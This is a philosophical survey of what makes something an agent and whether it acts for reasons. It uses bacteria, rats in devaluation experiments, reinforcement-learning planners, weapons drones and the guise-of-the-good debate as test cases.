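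A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors aren't actions, because no norm of hers governs them. A norm is something that one can fail to meet. Zárdai counts planets as agents, but they don't qualify by this standard, because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium's norms come from its own fragility. Its chemical reactions would run down if they didn't keep one another going, and the network needs food from outside, so there is something the bacterium has to do to go on existing. When a threat to that existence guides its behaviour, "a mere event or occurrence becomes valued".

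Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the idea by saying that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium, but nothing has gone wrong for the ball if someone tips it out.

The thermostat and the Harpy are not agents on this account, because engineers decided where each one begins and ends and what counts as its doing well. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency, which also rules out the imaginary weapon with its typed-in weights of 10 and 6. Being alive is sufficient for agency on this account but not necessary, so an artificial system that sustains itself in a similar way could also qualify.

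The table sets the verdicts side by side. Where an author didn't discuss a case, it applies the author's conditions.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Yes | Only if its rules can change |
| Dennett | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Frankfurt and Burge | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| Zárdai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

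There is some dispute even about how to classify bacteria. Fulda puts them between automata and thinkers, because they are too adaptive to be mere automata but can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers can. Fulda thinks that people misdescribe bacteria because they assume agency requires cognition, which forces them to call a bacterium either an automaton or a thinker.

### A profile instead of a yes or no

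Dung thinks that a plain yes or no throws away too much information, and rates each system on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* starts with the predictable goal-seeking that Dennett describes. At its higher levels, the system represents the value of outcomes separately from its actions and uses both to choose.
- *Autonomy* starts with being able to set oneself going, which a chatbot that waits for a prompt cannot do. Higher autonomy takes learning. A cat has a lot of it, since it picks up new preferences during its life.
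- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system has none if it only gives information to a human who then acts, a low level if it acts while a human supervises and corrects it, and a high level if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.
- *Planning* requires having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to. It increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
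- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, which Dung ties to having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons. Butlin thinks that acting for reasons takes less than this.

A system needs some minimal goal-directedness to score on any of the other dimensions, so a system with no goals at all isn't an agent. Beyond that, a system can score high on some dimensions and low on others. The Harpy has a goal, sets its own course once it is in the air, and needs no help to destroy a radar, so it scores high on efficacy. But a Harpy with a fixed library learns nothing in flight, hasn't learned what leads to what, and can't reflect on anything. A language model that only returns text has almost the opposite profile, with much more knowledge to plan with but no efficacy. Connecting it to tools for running programs or operating a robot would raise its efficacy without making it any better at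 reflecting.

Dung allows that one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule has an odd result for people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. Dung says that they lack efficacy but score high on everything else, so they don't have more agency overall than a Harpy. Dung could reply that the profiles already contain everything worth knowing and that it's a mistake to ask for a single ranking. But someone who thinks that reflecting on reasons matters far more than being able to destroy things will want to weight the dimensions, and the account doesn't supply weights.

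Engineers also use scales to rank AI systems, but these can measure something other than agency. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems in five levels by how much control people have given up. The levels range from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues question whether any of these systems has agency.

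### Whose goals are they?

Many people who accept that a machine pursues goals still feel that the goals belong to someone else. Popa gives the example of an app that monitors its users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. This makes sense if the aim is to get people to seek help, but the designers chose that aim. The app might set new goals, such as asking a user about sleep, but Popa regards these as sub-goals that serve what the designers wanted. Animals are different because their goals of surviving and reproducing don't come from a designer.

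Popa holds that AI systems can have minimal agency, though only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue goals of their own. Popa takes the conditions for minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, who begin with a rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. The app fits that description but not their full definition, which requires the norms to come from the system itself. So Popa's minimal agency is weaker than theirs and closer to Dennett's.

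Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that a bacterium has basic agency and current AI systems don't. Their reason is that the bacterium continually adjusts itself to survive, whereas AI systems optimise objectives that people specified in advance. They don't base the distinction on consciousness, since they don't think the bacterium is conscious either. They also argue that language models rely on static data and can't learn from what happens to them as they run. This argument is weaker because it applies only to systems built that way, and engineers could build others that keep learning.

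Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because training imposes values on a system that it can't examine or reject. They make this comparison when discussing full autonomy, and it works better there than as an argument about basic agency. A woman raised to obey her husband in everything may not be fully autonomous, but she still acts with a goal when she cooks his dinner.

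### Goals that nobody intended

Machine learning makes it harder to say that a machine's goals are just its designers' goals. Suppose engineers train a robot to collect apples in orchards where all the apples lie under trees. They then move it to a yard where the apples are in a crate, and it drives past the crate to search under a tree. The engineers didn't want the robot to head for trees whether or not there were apples there. Heading for trees isn't a useful sub-goal either, because it no longer helps the robot collect apples. According to Dung, developing goals that the designer didn't intentionally supply is part of what makes a system highly autonomous.

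But a goal doesn't become the machine's own just because nobody else wanted it. A clock that gains five minutes a day does something its maker never intended, and no one thinks running fast is the clock's goal. The case is stronger for the robot, which will steer around a wheelbarrow to get to the tree. For a follower of Dennett, that may be enough to make the goal the robot's own. An enactivist will ask what happens to the robot if it never reaches a tree, because if nothing does, the robot has nothing at stake.

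### Goals that evolution fixed

*E. coli* inherits its attraction to sugar in its genes, and it can't examine or reject that attraction any more than a language model can reject its training. Anyone who counts the bacterium as an agent but excludes the model because its goal was fixed in advance needs to explain why a fixed goal disqualifies only the model.

One answer is that evolution isn't a person and has no purposes, so the bacterium's goals can't belong to anyone else. A test case is a laboratory that builds a living copy of *E. coli*, molecule by molecule, to clean up spilled syrup. Popa holds that the aims of the research project would explain what artificial organisms do, including any ability to reproduce. Yet the copy would swim, feed and starve exactly as the original does. If only the original has goals of its own, the only reason is that the two have different origins.

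Popa has a good reason to care about origins, since they help us find the people responsible when an AI system does harm. If the copy contaminated a river, we would want to know who made it and why. But its history seems a poor reason to deny that the copy is pursuing sugar. Dung thinks an account of agency shouldn't depend on whether evolution or a designer produced the agent. The example of sheepdogs supports this view. Breeders selected dogs for herding over generations to serve their own purposes, but a collie that rounds up ducks in a park is still doing it for itself.

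The enactivist account handles the copy well, because what matters is how a system keeps itself going, not who made it. The copy would be an agent for the same reason as the original. But how much must be at stake? Engineers can build a robot that monitors its battery and returns to its charger when power runs low. An enactivist can reply that a bacterium rebuilds and repairs itself, while the robot depends on a workshop for every part. The robot also stays intact when its battery is flat and can be recharged a year later, whereas a starving cell breaks down. But being able to stop and restart can't rule the robot out, because some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity and then revive.

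Living things also do much that doesn't help them survive. A person on hunger strike acts against her own survival and is plainly an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that norms can also come from habits and other self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. That seems necessary, but it makes the account less clear about machines, since a robot might develop self-sustaining habits too, a possibility they welcome. The Harpy still wouldn't count as an agent, because its engineers set the standard it meets, and it meets that standard by blowing itself up.

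### Does any of this require value?

Of the accounts in the table, only Barandiaran and colleagues' requires an agent to have a relation to value. Things must be able to go well or badly for the agent itself, which is the simplest form of value for the chooser. Formosa and colleagues rely on much the same idea when they describe an agent as avoiding whatever threatens its self-maintenance. The bacterium has this relation to sugar without representing how good sugar is or caring about it as a parent cares about a child. Dung's scale includes value representation, but only towards the upper end of goal-directedness, and a system can be an agent without reaching that level.

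If any of these accounts is right about minimal agents, an agent doesn't need to understand that an outcome matters or why. An enactivist can still deny that the drone above the road is an agent, but only because the drone itself has nothing at stake, whether or not it understands what the four people in the truck could lose.

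## Does acting for a reason require representing how good the outcome is?

A bacterium can swim towards sugar without representing how good sugar is. Acting for a reason seems to require more. One proposal is that it requires *goal-directed control*, which means choosing an action based on both what it leads to and how much that outcome is now worth. The alternative is habit, where a familiar situation triggers an action that has been rewarded before. A man who has just moved house and drives to his old address after work is acting from habit, since he knows he no longer lives there.

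### The devaluation experiment

A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may be pressing to get the food or out of habit, and the two cases look the same from outside. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told them apart by making the rats averse to the food after they had learned to press for it.

In two experiments, Adams and Dickinson let hungry rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then taught the experimental group to dislike the food they had worked for and the control group to dislike the free food. They did this by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats got the lever back,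 pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food during the main test mattered because the rats could otherwise have learned during it that pressing now produced something disgusting. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is nasty.

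After much longer training, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want, and researchers then classify the pressing as a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes an exception, in which rats pressed a lever for alcohol. Even after at least 100 training sessions, the rats as a group pressed less if they had just had some alcohol than if they had just had sugar. Over time, some individuals became less sensitive to having just had alcohol, and others became more sensitive.

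If acting for a reason requires goal-directed control, practice can take a rat from moving its paw for a reason to making the same movement without acting for a reason.

### Do people form habits in the same way?

Researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect of long training in people. The first apparent success came in 2009, when Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. People who trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who trained for one day.

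*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long training, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

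Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many apparent habits aren't habits, because someone who is full of crisps may still press keys to earn more for later, or because there is nothing else to do. They therefore used money, and turned one of two rewards into a loss. Training for three days instead of one made no difference to how much the 107 students cut back on pressing for the reward that had become a loss. The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the loss as less unpleasant, and some may have misunderstood the instructions.

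Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success by running the experiment on people's own phones. Participants could open an app at any time to search for gold, which the researchers exchanged for real money. On the third or the tenth day, participants saw a message that the warehouse was full, so they couldn't keep any more gold that day, though each visit still cost them a little. People who had used the app for longer reduced their visits less. But an index of how much each person adapted was almost the same after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45), so the result is not clear-cut.

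In a second standard test for habits, responding starts to prevent the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't reveal the effect of long training either.

These difficulties make failing a devaluation test weaker evidence than it first appears. An agent that carries on as before may not represent the outcome's value, or the experimenters may have failed to change how it represents that value.

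### Why a rat may need to taste the food again

Making a rat ill after it eats a food may not be enough to make it work less for that food. In the 1981 experiments, the rats ate the food and fell ill several times, so they had chances to find out that it now tasted bad. Balleine and Dickinson later let thirsty rats press for sugar water in a single session and made them ill once. Balleine and colleagues recount that only the rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test pressed less. The others pressed about as much as rats whose illness had come too late for them to connect it with the sugar water.

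Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed for food pellets, unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Learning what something is worth by consuming it is called *incentive learning*. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) distinguish it from a more direct effect, in which cues associated with food prompt an animal to act.

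People sometimes need incentive learning too. Someone who gets food poisoning from mussels may order them again a month later and realize only at the first bite that she can't stand them.

Robert Rescorla found that rats could change their behaviour without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues think this depends on how close the action is to the food. They taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. An injection made half of the rats ill straight afterwards and the other half ill six hours later. The next day, the rats that had been ill straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. Cues near the food may therefore affect the last action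 directly, while earlier actions depend on a value that the rat has learned by tasting.

Incentive learning is good evidence that rats represent value. Tasting sugar water changes how often a rat pulls a chain, which suggests that the rat stores a value for the sugar and not only for the pulling. But incentive learning is also a reason to doubt that the rat understands why the sugar is bad, because getting ill after drinking it did not change how often the rat pulled the chain until it tasted the sugar again.

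### Stored values and planning in machines

Engineers build both kinds of control into machines through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how it works. At each step the system observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a *reward*. The reward concerns only what has just happened. The *value* of an action is the total reward the system can expect from then on. In a video game, climbing a ladder might earn no points but lead to a room full of treasure, so its immediate reward would be zero but its value would be high.

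One method, *Q-learning*, stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every action, the system calculates an error:

error = *R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the system has just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of the action it took, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts the stored value to remove part of the error. Over many games, a high value spreads backwards from picking up the treasure to entering the room to climbing the ladder. The system ends up climbing the ladder without storing any information about where the ladder goes.

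A planning system does store that information. It learns a model of which outcomes each action leads to and how likely they are, and keeps a separate record of what each outcome is worth. In the simplest case it then calculates:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

This is the same calculation as expected utility, with numbers that the system may have learned. If turning left leads to food (worth 10) 70% of the time and to water (worth 6) otherwise, its expected value is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 6) = 8.8. For longer sequences, the system also adds the discounted value of the best action it could take next.

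Suppose that left always leads to food, worth 10, and right always leads to water, worth 6. After enough training, both kinds of system go left. Then the food becomes worthless. The planner recalculates and gets 0 for left and 6 for right, so it goes right at once. The system with stored values still has a 10 for left. If each trip moves the stored value one-fifth of the way towards the new result, the system goes left three more times before that value drops below 6.

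| Trip after the change | Stored value of left | System with stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Goes left | Goes right |
| 2 | 8 | Goes left | Goes right |
| 3 | 6.4 | Goes left | Goes right |
| 4 | 5.12 | Goes right | Goes right |

The planner switches only because its record for food has changed from 10 to 0. Somebody could have typed in the new number, or the planner could have found some of the spoiled food elsewhere and received no reward for it. Without that change, the planner would go left too, like a rat that hasn't yet tasted the sugar again.

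The system with stored values can also switch at once if it has had the right training. An engineer could train it on some days with a green light and good food, and on others with a red light and worthless food. It would learn separate action values for each light and go right as soon as the light turned red. Passing a devaluation test is therefore good evidence of a value representation only if the change is new to the system, as it was for Adams and Dickinson's rats.

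Even the stored 10 arguably represents an expected reward. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) treats expected rewards as among the things that reinforcement learning systems represent. But this 10 is assigned to turning left, not to the food, so it doesn't help if the food turns up on the right.

### Butlin's case that planners act for reasons

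In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems which use a model to look ahead are capable of acting for reasons. Applied to the maze, the argument goes like this:

1. To act for a reason is to do something because of a consideration that counts in its favour. (Some philosophers would add that the consideration must appear good to the agent.)
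2. Given the planner's goals, the fact that left leads to food counts in favour of going left.
3. The planner represents this fact, and goes left because of it.
4. So the planner goes left for a reason.

The system with stored values fails at the third step. It acquired its value of 10 for left because left leads to food, but nothing in the system represents that fact when it chooses.

Butlin still counts both systems as minimal agents, because each has learned to produce actions for what they make possible later. An image classifier can't learn to use its labels as a means to anything, because labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin treats learning as essential, and denies that a planner is an agent if a programmer supplied its whole model. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about reasons, which depends on how a system chooses now. A planner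 given a map of the maze would represent the same fact as one that had learned the map, and would switch to the water just as quickly.

Acting for a reason may not require representing how good the outcome is. Suppose a navigation program has a single destination, the airport, and finds that the ring road leads there. Given that goal, this fact counts in favour of the ring road, and the program takes the ring road because of it. The program doesn't need a number for how good it would be to reach the airport. We could call the label that marks the airport as the destination a value representation with two settings, destination or not, but then the requirement is very easy to meet. A system needs a finer-grained representation once it has to trade one outcome off against another, such as food against water.

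*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency, which seems to exclude systems that only store action values. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even these systems can have intent, drawing on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") and slow deliberation. Courts have never had to decide which kind of thinking intent requires, because most humans can do both.

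This view has some merit, since an experienced driver who brakes at a red light without thinking still brakes on purpose. But she also knows what braking is for and could work out what to do if the brakes failed. A system that only looks up stored values has no slower process to fall back on.

### Do reasons have to be open to reflection?

Dung replies that Butlin has shown only that planners have goal-directed control. A reason must also be a reason *for the system*, and representing a fact and calculating with it may not be enough for that. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, her brain predicts where various movements would take her hand and uses the predictions to steer it. She can't reflect on these predictions or call them to mind. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, these predictions would count as her reasons for moving her fingers as she does.

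Dung proposes two conditions that are together sufficient. The first is having beliefs, though they needn't be just like human ones. They must have some internal structure, change in response to new evidence, and be separate enough from motivation to combine with different goals. Dung thinks some present or near-future planning systems might qualify. The second condition is being able to represent one's reasons as reasons, and to endorse or revise them after thinking about them. The maze planner can't do this, because it has no way to evaluate whether the fact that left leads to food is a good reason to go left.

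Dung leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough for acting for a reason, and it probably would be. A two-year-old who pushes a chair to the counter because the biscuits are up there seems to have a reason for pushing it, even if she doesn't know what a reason is.

A weaker condition could also handle the cup case. Perhaps a consideration is the agent's own reason if it is available to guide the agent's behaviour in general. The brain's predictions about the hand are available for little besides steering the hand, whereas the value the rat places on sugar affects what it does with a lever or a chain. But the maze planner meets this condition easily, because its only behaviour is going left or right. Someone who shares Dung's doubts may therefore think the condition is too weak.

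Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, objects to explaining agency through planning for a different reason, which is that the value of an action mixes up what the action does with how much people happen to want its effects at the time. Liljeholm still accepts that the planner's numbers correspond fairly well to the desires and beliefs in philosophers' accounts of action.

Imagine two rooms with two buttons each. In the first room, one button usually delivers food and the other usually delivers water. In the second, both buttons deliver the same mixture. If you are equally hungry and thirsty, all four buttons have the same expected value. But after a large meal you will want water, and you can choose it only in the first room. Liljeholm therefore proposes to measure agency by how much the probable outcomes of the available actions differ, regardless of their value. This is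 a good measure of how much control a room offers, but not of whether someone in it is acting for a reason, since a rat pressing buttons purely from habit would get the same score.

### Pulling in one direction

A system can plan well at every moment and still get nothing done. Suppose the values in the maze planner fluctuate, so that food is worth more one second and water the next. The planner heads for the food, turns back for the water, and keeps switching without reaching either, even though each turn is the best choice by its current values.

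Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of AI agency have neglected the problem of how a system's goals work together. If we attribute goals to a system only because doing so helps us predict its behaviour, as Dennett does, the goals must have some coherence, because we couldn't make sense of behaviour that kept undoing itself. But if goals are real states inside the system, they might not work together. Shea thinks an AI system is more of an agent if it has better ways of coordinating its goals.

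Shea describes a buffet guest who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. To do reasonably well at both, he has to weigh the food against his reputation in roughly the same way from one minute to the next. Shea adds that this consistency matters more when planning is more sophisticated, because one action can then undermine another in more ways. People are often incoherent, so unity of purpose has to be a matter of degree.

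A system with several goals has a further use for value representations, because it needs a fairly stable way to compare those goals. But stability alone doesn't make the comparison sensible. For example, a person who always ranked a little more food above his oldest friendship would have unity of purpose, even though his priorities were poor.

### Is passing the test a sign of understanding?

The imaginary weapon that counts deaths would pass a devaluation test. Suppose its commander learns that the truck is a decoy and lowers the gain for a hit from 10 to 0. The score for firing falls from 5 to −3, below the 0 for withdrawing, so the weapon immediately holds its fire, without needing any practice with decoys. The gain even counts as a value representation, because it stands for how good it is to destroy the truck and affects the scores for both firing now and waiting.

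Yet this weapon would also destroy a truck taking a generator to a hospital without power. Passing the test shows that a system can use a new value once it has one. The commander had to work out that destroying a decoy is pointless, and the weapon only received the result.

Players of Gera and colleagues' phone game had to work out more for themselves. They were told only that the warehouse was full, not that gold was now worth nothing. To see why they should stop searching, they had to connect this with their reason for wanting gold, which was to store it and exchange it for money. An engineer could get a program to pass this particular test with a single rule that sets the value of gold to 0 when the warehouse is full.

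The rule wouldn't help if the researchers ran out of money, or if the gold belonged to another player. A player who understood why the gold mattered could work out what difference either situation made, even without having faced it before. The rats that kept working for sugar until they tasted it again couldn't do this, even though they had already been ill from it.

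## Must an agent see some good in what it does?

A player who stopped searching for gold when the warehouse was full could have explained that there was no longer any point. Many philosophers think that people who act intentionally always see some point, or something good, in what they are doing. They call this thesis the *guise of the good*, and versions of it go back to Plato and Aristotle. If it applies to machines, a program that picks the option with the highest score isn't acting intentionally unless it sees something good about that option.

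An agent can see good in an action without thinking it morally good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, notes that psychopaths are not counterexamples to the thesis that agents must see some good in what they do, because they can see other kinds of good in their actions. The agent can also be mistaken. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, gives the example of Jill, who kills her uncle to inherit his money. She meets the requirement because she sees something good in inheriting, even if her uncle had cut her out of his will the week before.

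The agent also doesn't have to see good in everything she brings about. Raz imagines Ignatius, who blows up an airliner to destroy some incriminating documents on board, knowing that everyone on the plane will die. He kills the passengers intentionally, but he sees no good in their deaths, only in getting rid of the documents. The thesis therefore requires much less than an understanding of value, since Ignatius could satisfy it without grasping what the passengers' lives were worth.

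### How much good, and what counts as seeing it?

The most extreme version comes from Plato's Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong willingly, as Kirwin recounts in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*. Yet a man can pour a fourth glass of wine while thinking that he ought to go to bed. Donald Davidson defended a strong version that tries to allow for this. He held that someone who judges one action better than another wants more to do the better one. But he also held that the drinker can judge bed better after considering everything, and still act on an unqualified judgement that the wine is better. Most defenders hold a weaker version, in which the drinker only has to see something good about the wine, such as its taste.

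Defenders also disagree about what it takes to see something as good. Raz thinks it takes a belief, although the person needn't be thinking about it at the time or have a general concept of value. He applies this to intentions, but requiring a belief seems too much for mere desires. Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player doesn't believe hitting him would be good in any way. Tenenbaum therefore treats desires as *appearances* of the good. Hitting the opponent looks good to the player even though he knows better, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them.

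Philosophers also disagree about whose actions the thesis covers. Raz limits it to creatures that have concepts, and mainly to what they do for a purpose, which leaves out absent-mindedly running a hand through one's hair. Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, start with all living things, arguing that we can understand a plant's or animal's pursuit of a goal only in relation to what is good for that kind of thing. Rational creatures differ because they can think of what they pursue as good.

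Thomas Hobbes held that when a man calls something good, he means only that he desires it. The thesis is then automatically true of everyone who desires anything, but we learn nothing about desire from it. Tenenbaum points out that this goes against the original idea that desire has an aim partly independent of the desire itself, as belief aims at the truth.

### The saucer of mud

In her book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thinks a listener would try to find out what seems desirable to him about the mud. If he insists that nothing about it seems desirable and he just happens to want it, she thinks he is talking nonsense. But if he said it smelled like the riverbank where he grew up, we would understand him.

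Tenenbaum finds the example hard to judge. A saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and "wanting a saucer of mud" may sound odd for that reason alone. Changing the example so that the man wants to hold the saucer easily fixes this problem. A critic can then answer that wanting to hold a saucer of mud for no reason is unusual but possible.

Warren Quinn invented a similar character, whom Boswell (2018) discusses in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*. The man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio within reach, but not to hear music or the news, or for any other result. Most people feel that his behaviour is missing something, and T. M. Scanlon used the example to argue that an ordinary desire involves a tendency to see something good in its object. Boyle and Lavin accept this conclusion but warn that such examples may show only how English speakers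 use the word "desire".

Raz offers an argument that depends less on odd characters. When people act intentionally, their beliefs about the action lead them to do it and guide them until they have finished. Raz thinks this suggests that they approve of the action in light of those beliefs, and approving of something means thinking that it has some value. Suppose we explain why Jill killed her uncle by saying that she was jealous, that the blood rushed to her head, or that she wanted his money. The first two might explain how she lost control and killed him by accident, but only the third explains why she decided to kill him instead of resisting the urge.

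The doubtful step in the argument is the move from being guided in an action to approving of it. What a Harpy drone's software detects about a radar also guides the drone all the way to its target, but few people would conclude that the drone approves of the attack. Raz could answer that the drone has no beliefs, but then the argument depends largely on having beliefs. Raz also admits that saying agents endorse what they do is a metaphor.

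Tenenbaum gives a different reason to accept the thesis. Someone who believes a rumour on poor evidence has failed by the standards of belief itself, because belief aims at the truth. If action aims at the good, then someone who acts for bad reasons has likewise failed by the standards of action. This would explain why we can criticise people's reasons for acting, and not only their skill in carrying out their plans. However, the standards we use to criticise those reasons might have another source, since we can criticise a burglar for harming his victims without supposing that burglary, or action in general, aims at the good.

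### Wanting what is bad

In 1979 Michael Stocker objected that people often want things because they are bad. Boyle and Lavin quote several of his examples, including a person whose day has gone so badly that he thinks he might as well ruin the little he got done. They reply that such people want to get even, and that seeing an action as a way of getting even means seeing something good in it. This reply is convincing when a jilted lover wants revenge. It is much less convincing when someone wrecks his own work, since a bad day can't wrong anyone. Boyle and Lavin grant that the revenge may be a fantasy, but they think it still expresses a primitive desire for justice.

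Anscombe used the same strategy on Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who resolves, "Evil be thou my Good." She suggested that he could see something good in evil, namely the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) complains that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who at heart still loves what is good.

If defenders can always find some hidden good, it is hard to see what could count against the thesis. Raz accepts that our only ground for thinking that someone sees good in an action will sometimes be the thesis itself. He compares this to inferring that a man believes his brother is unmarried because he believes that his brother is a bachelor. That inference is fair once we know what "bachelor" means. But an inference that relies on the thesis can't persuade anyone who doubts it, so defenders still need an independent argument.

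Velleman also has a theory of desire that explains how people can want what is bad. Believing that it is raining and imagining that it is raining both involve treating it as true, but only belief aims at getting the truth right. That is why I can imagine being five inches taller than I am but can't believe it. If desire aimed at the good in the same way, nobody could want something because it was bad. Since people do want such things, Velleman concludes that desire aims only at what is attainable. Someone can wish she had never been born, but she can't desire it, because she knows it is too late.

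Actions can be as perverse as desires. Velleman describes being in such deep despair that he smashes crockery because doing so is worthless. He isn't trying to feel better, and if smashing things seemed good, he wouldn't do it.

But Velleman concedes that a person in despair still cares about doing what makes sense, and thinks that in this mood it makes sense to do something worthless. Kirwin argues that this concession keeps much of the spirit of the guise of the good, because the person still sees something as supporting what he does. She calls this broader idea the "guise of the normative". It accounts for Satan better than Anscombe's reply does, because it allows him to treat the badness of an act as a reason for it without secretly admiring something good.

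### Reasons that don't justify

Kieran Setiya rejects even the broader idea. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona didn't justify killing her, and Setiya thinks people can act on a reason even while seeing that it doesn't justify what they're doing. Orsi's survey, also called *The Guise of the Good*, repeats Setiya's example of a father who flees a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. The father can say that the danger is his reason for fleeing and that it doesn't justify fleeing at all.

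Tenenbaum and Kirwin both warn that a person may be unable to think something about himself even though it is true. It can be raining while I don't believe that it is, but I can't sensibly think, "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." Perhaps the father similarly can't sensibly think that he is fleeing for a reason that gives no support to fleeing.

The father's words don't sound as absurd as the sentence about the rain, but they may not contradict the weak version of the thesis. He presumably sees something good in staying alive, though he can't justify saving himself and leaving his family behind. To refute the weak version, Setiya needs a case where the father sees nothing good in surviving and still runs in order to survive, which is much harder to imagine.

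### Dogs and small children

Small children pose a simpler problem for the view that an agent must see some good in what it does. Velleman observes that a young child wants things long before she has the concept of something being worth wanting. Adults have to teach her that concept, and Velleman doesn't see how they could do it except by correcting desires she already has. Dogs never learn the concept, yet a dog that runs to the door when its owner comes home seems to do so on purpose.

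Raz sets such cases aside because he thinks the conditions for acting intentionally are radically different for animals without concepts. Tenenbaum tries to include them. Someone who believes that it is raining doesn't need a further belief that "it is raining" is true, because treating something as true is part of believing it. Similarly, treating something as good could be part of desiring it. A child could then want a biscuit without any thought that contained the concept *good*.

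Boswell doubts that this is enough, because the thesis requires the good to guide an agent because the agent has some awareness of it, not blindly, as the shape of a bowl guides a marble to the bottom. Boswell hopes to include animals and children by allowing that they can represent something as good without a concept of goodness, much as someone can see a particular shade of blue without a word or concept for it. Jennifer Hawkins, whose view Orsi describes, suggests that grabbing a toy can simply feel to a baby like the thing to do.

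These are reasonable attempts to explain how a baby could see something as good. But they also make the requirement easier to satisfy, so it is less clear why a machine couldn't satisfy it too.

### What is wrong with the man who turns on radios?

Quinn's radio man is the person in this debate who most resembles a machine that maximises a score. Suppose a robot scores each option by how many radios it would leave playing. Like the man, it turns on every radio it can reach, and neither of them does so for the sake of the sound. If the man isn't acting for a reason, it seems that the robot isn't either, though that depends on what is wrong with the man.

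The usual answer is that the man sees nothing good in turning on radios. Another possible answer is that his disposition to turn them on is isolated from everything else he wants. It didn't arise from his love of music, and he won't give it up even if the noise keeps him awake. We can change the story to see how much each answer explains.

Suppose the man's disposition to turn on radios is well connected to the rest of his life, but he still sees nothing good in turning them on. He carries spare batteries and skips lunch to get to a shop full of radios, but he leaves them off when his daughter is asleep. His behaviour now looks less like a tic and more like a project, and other people could predict it and bargain with him over it. But they would still want to know what he saw in it, and they would be baffled if he answered "nothing".

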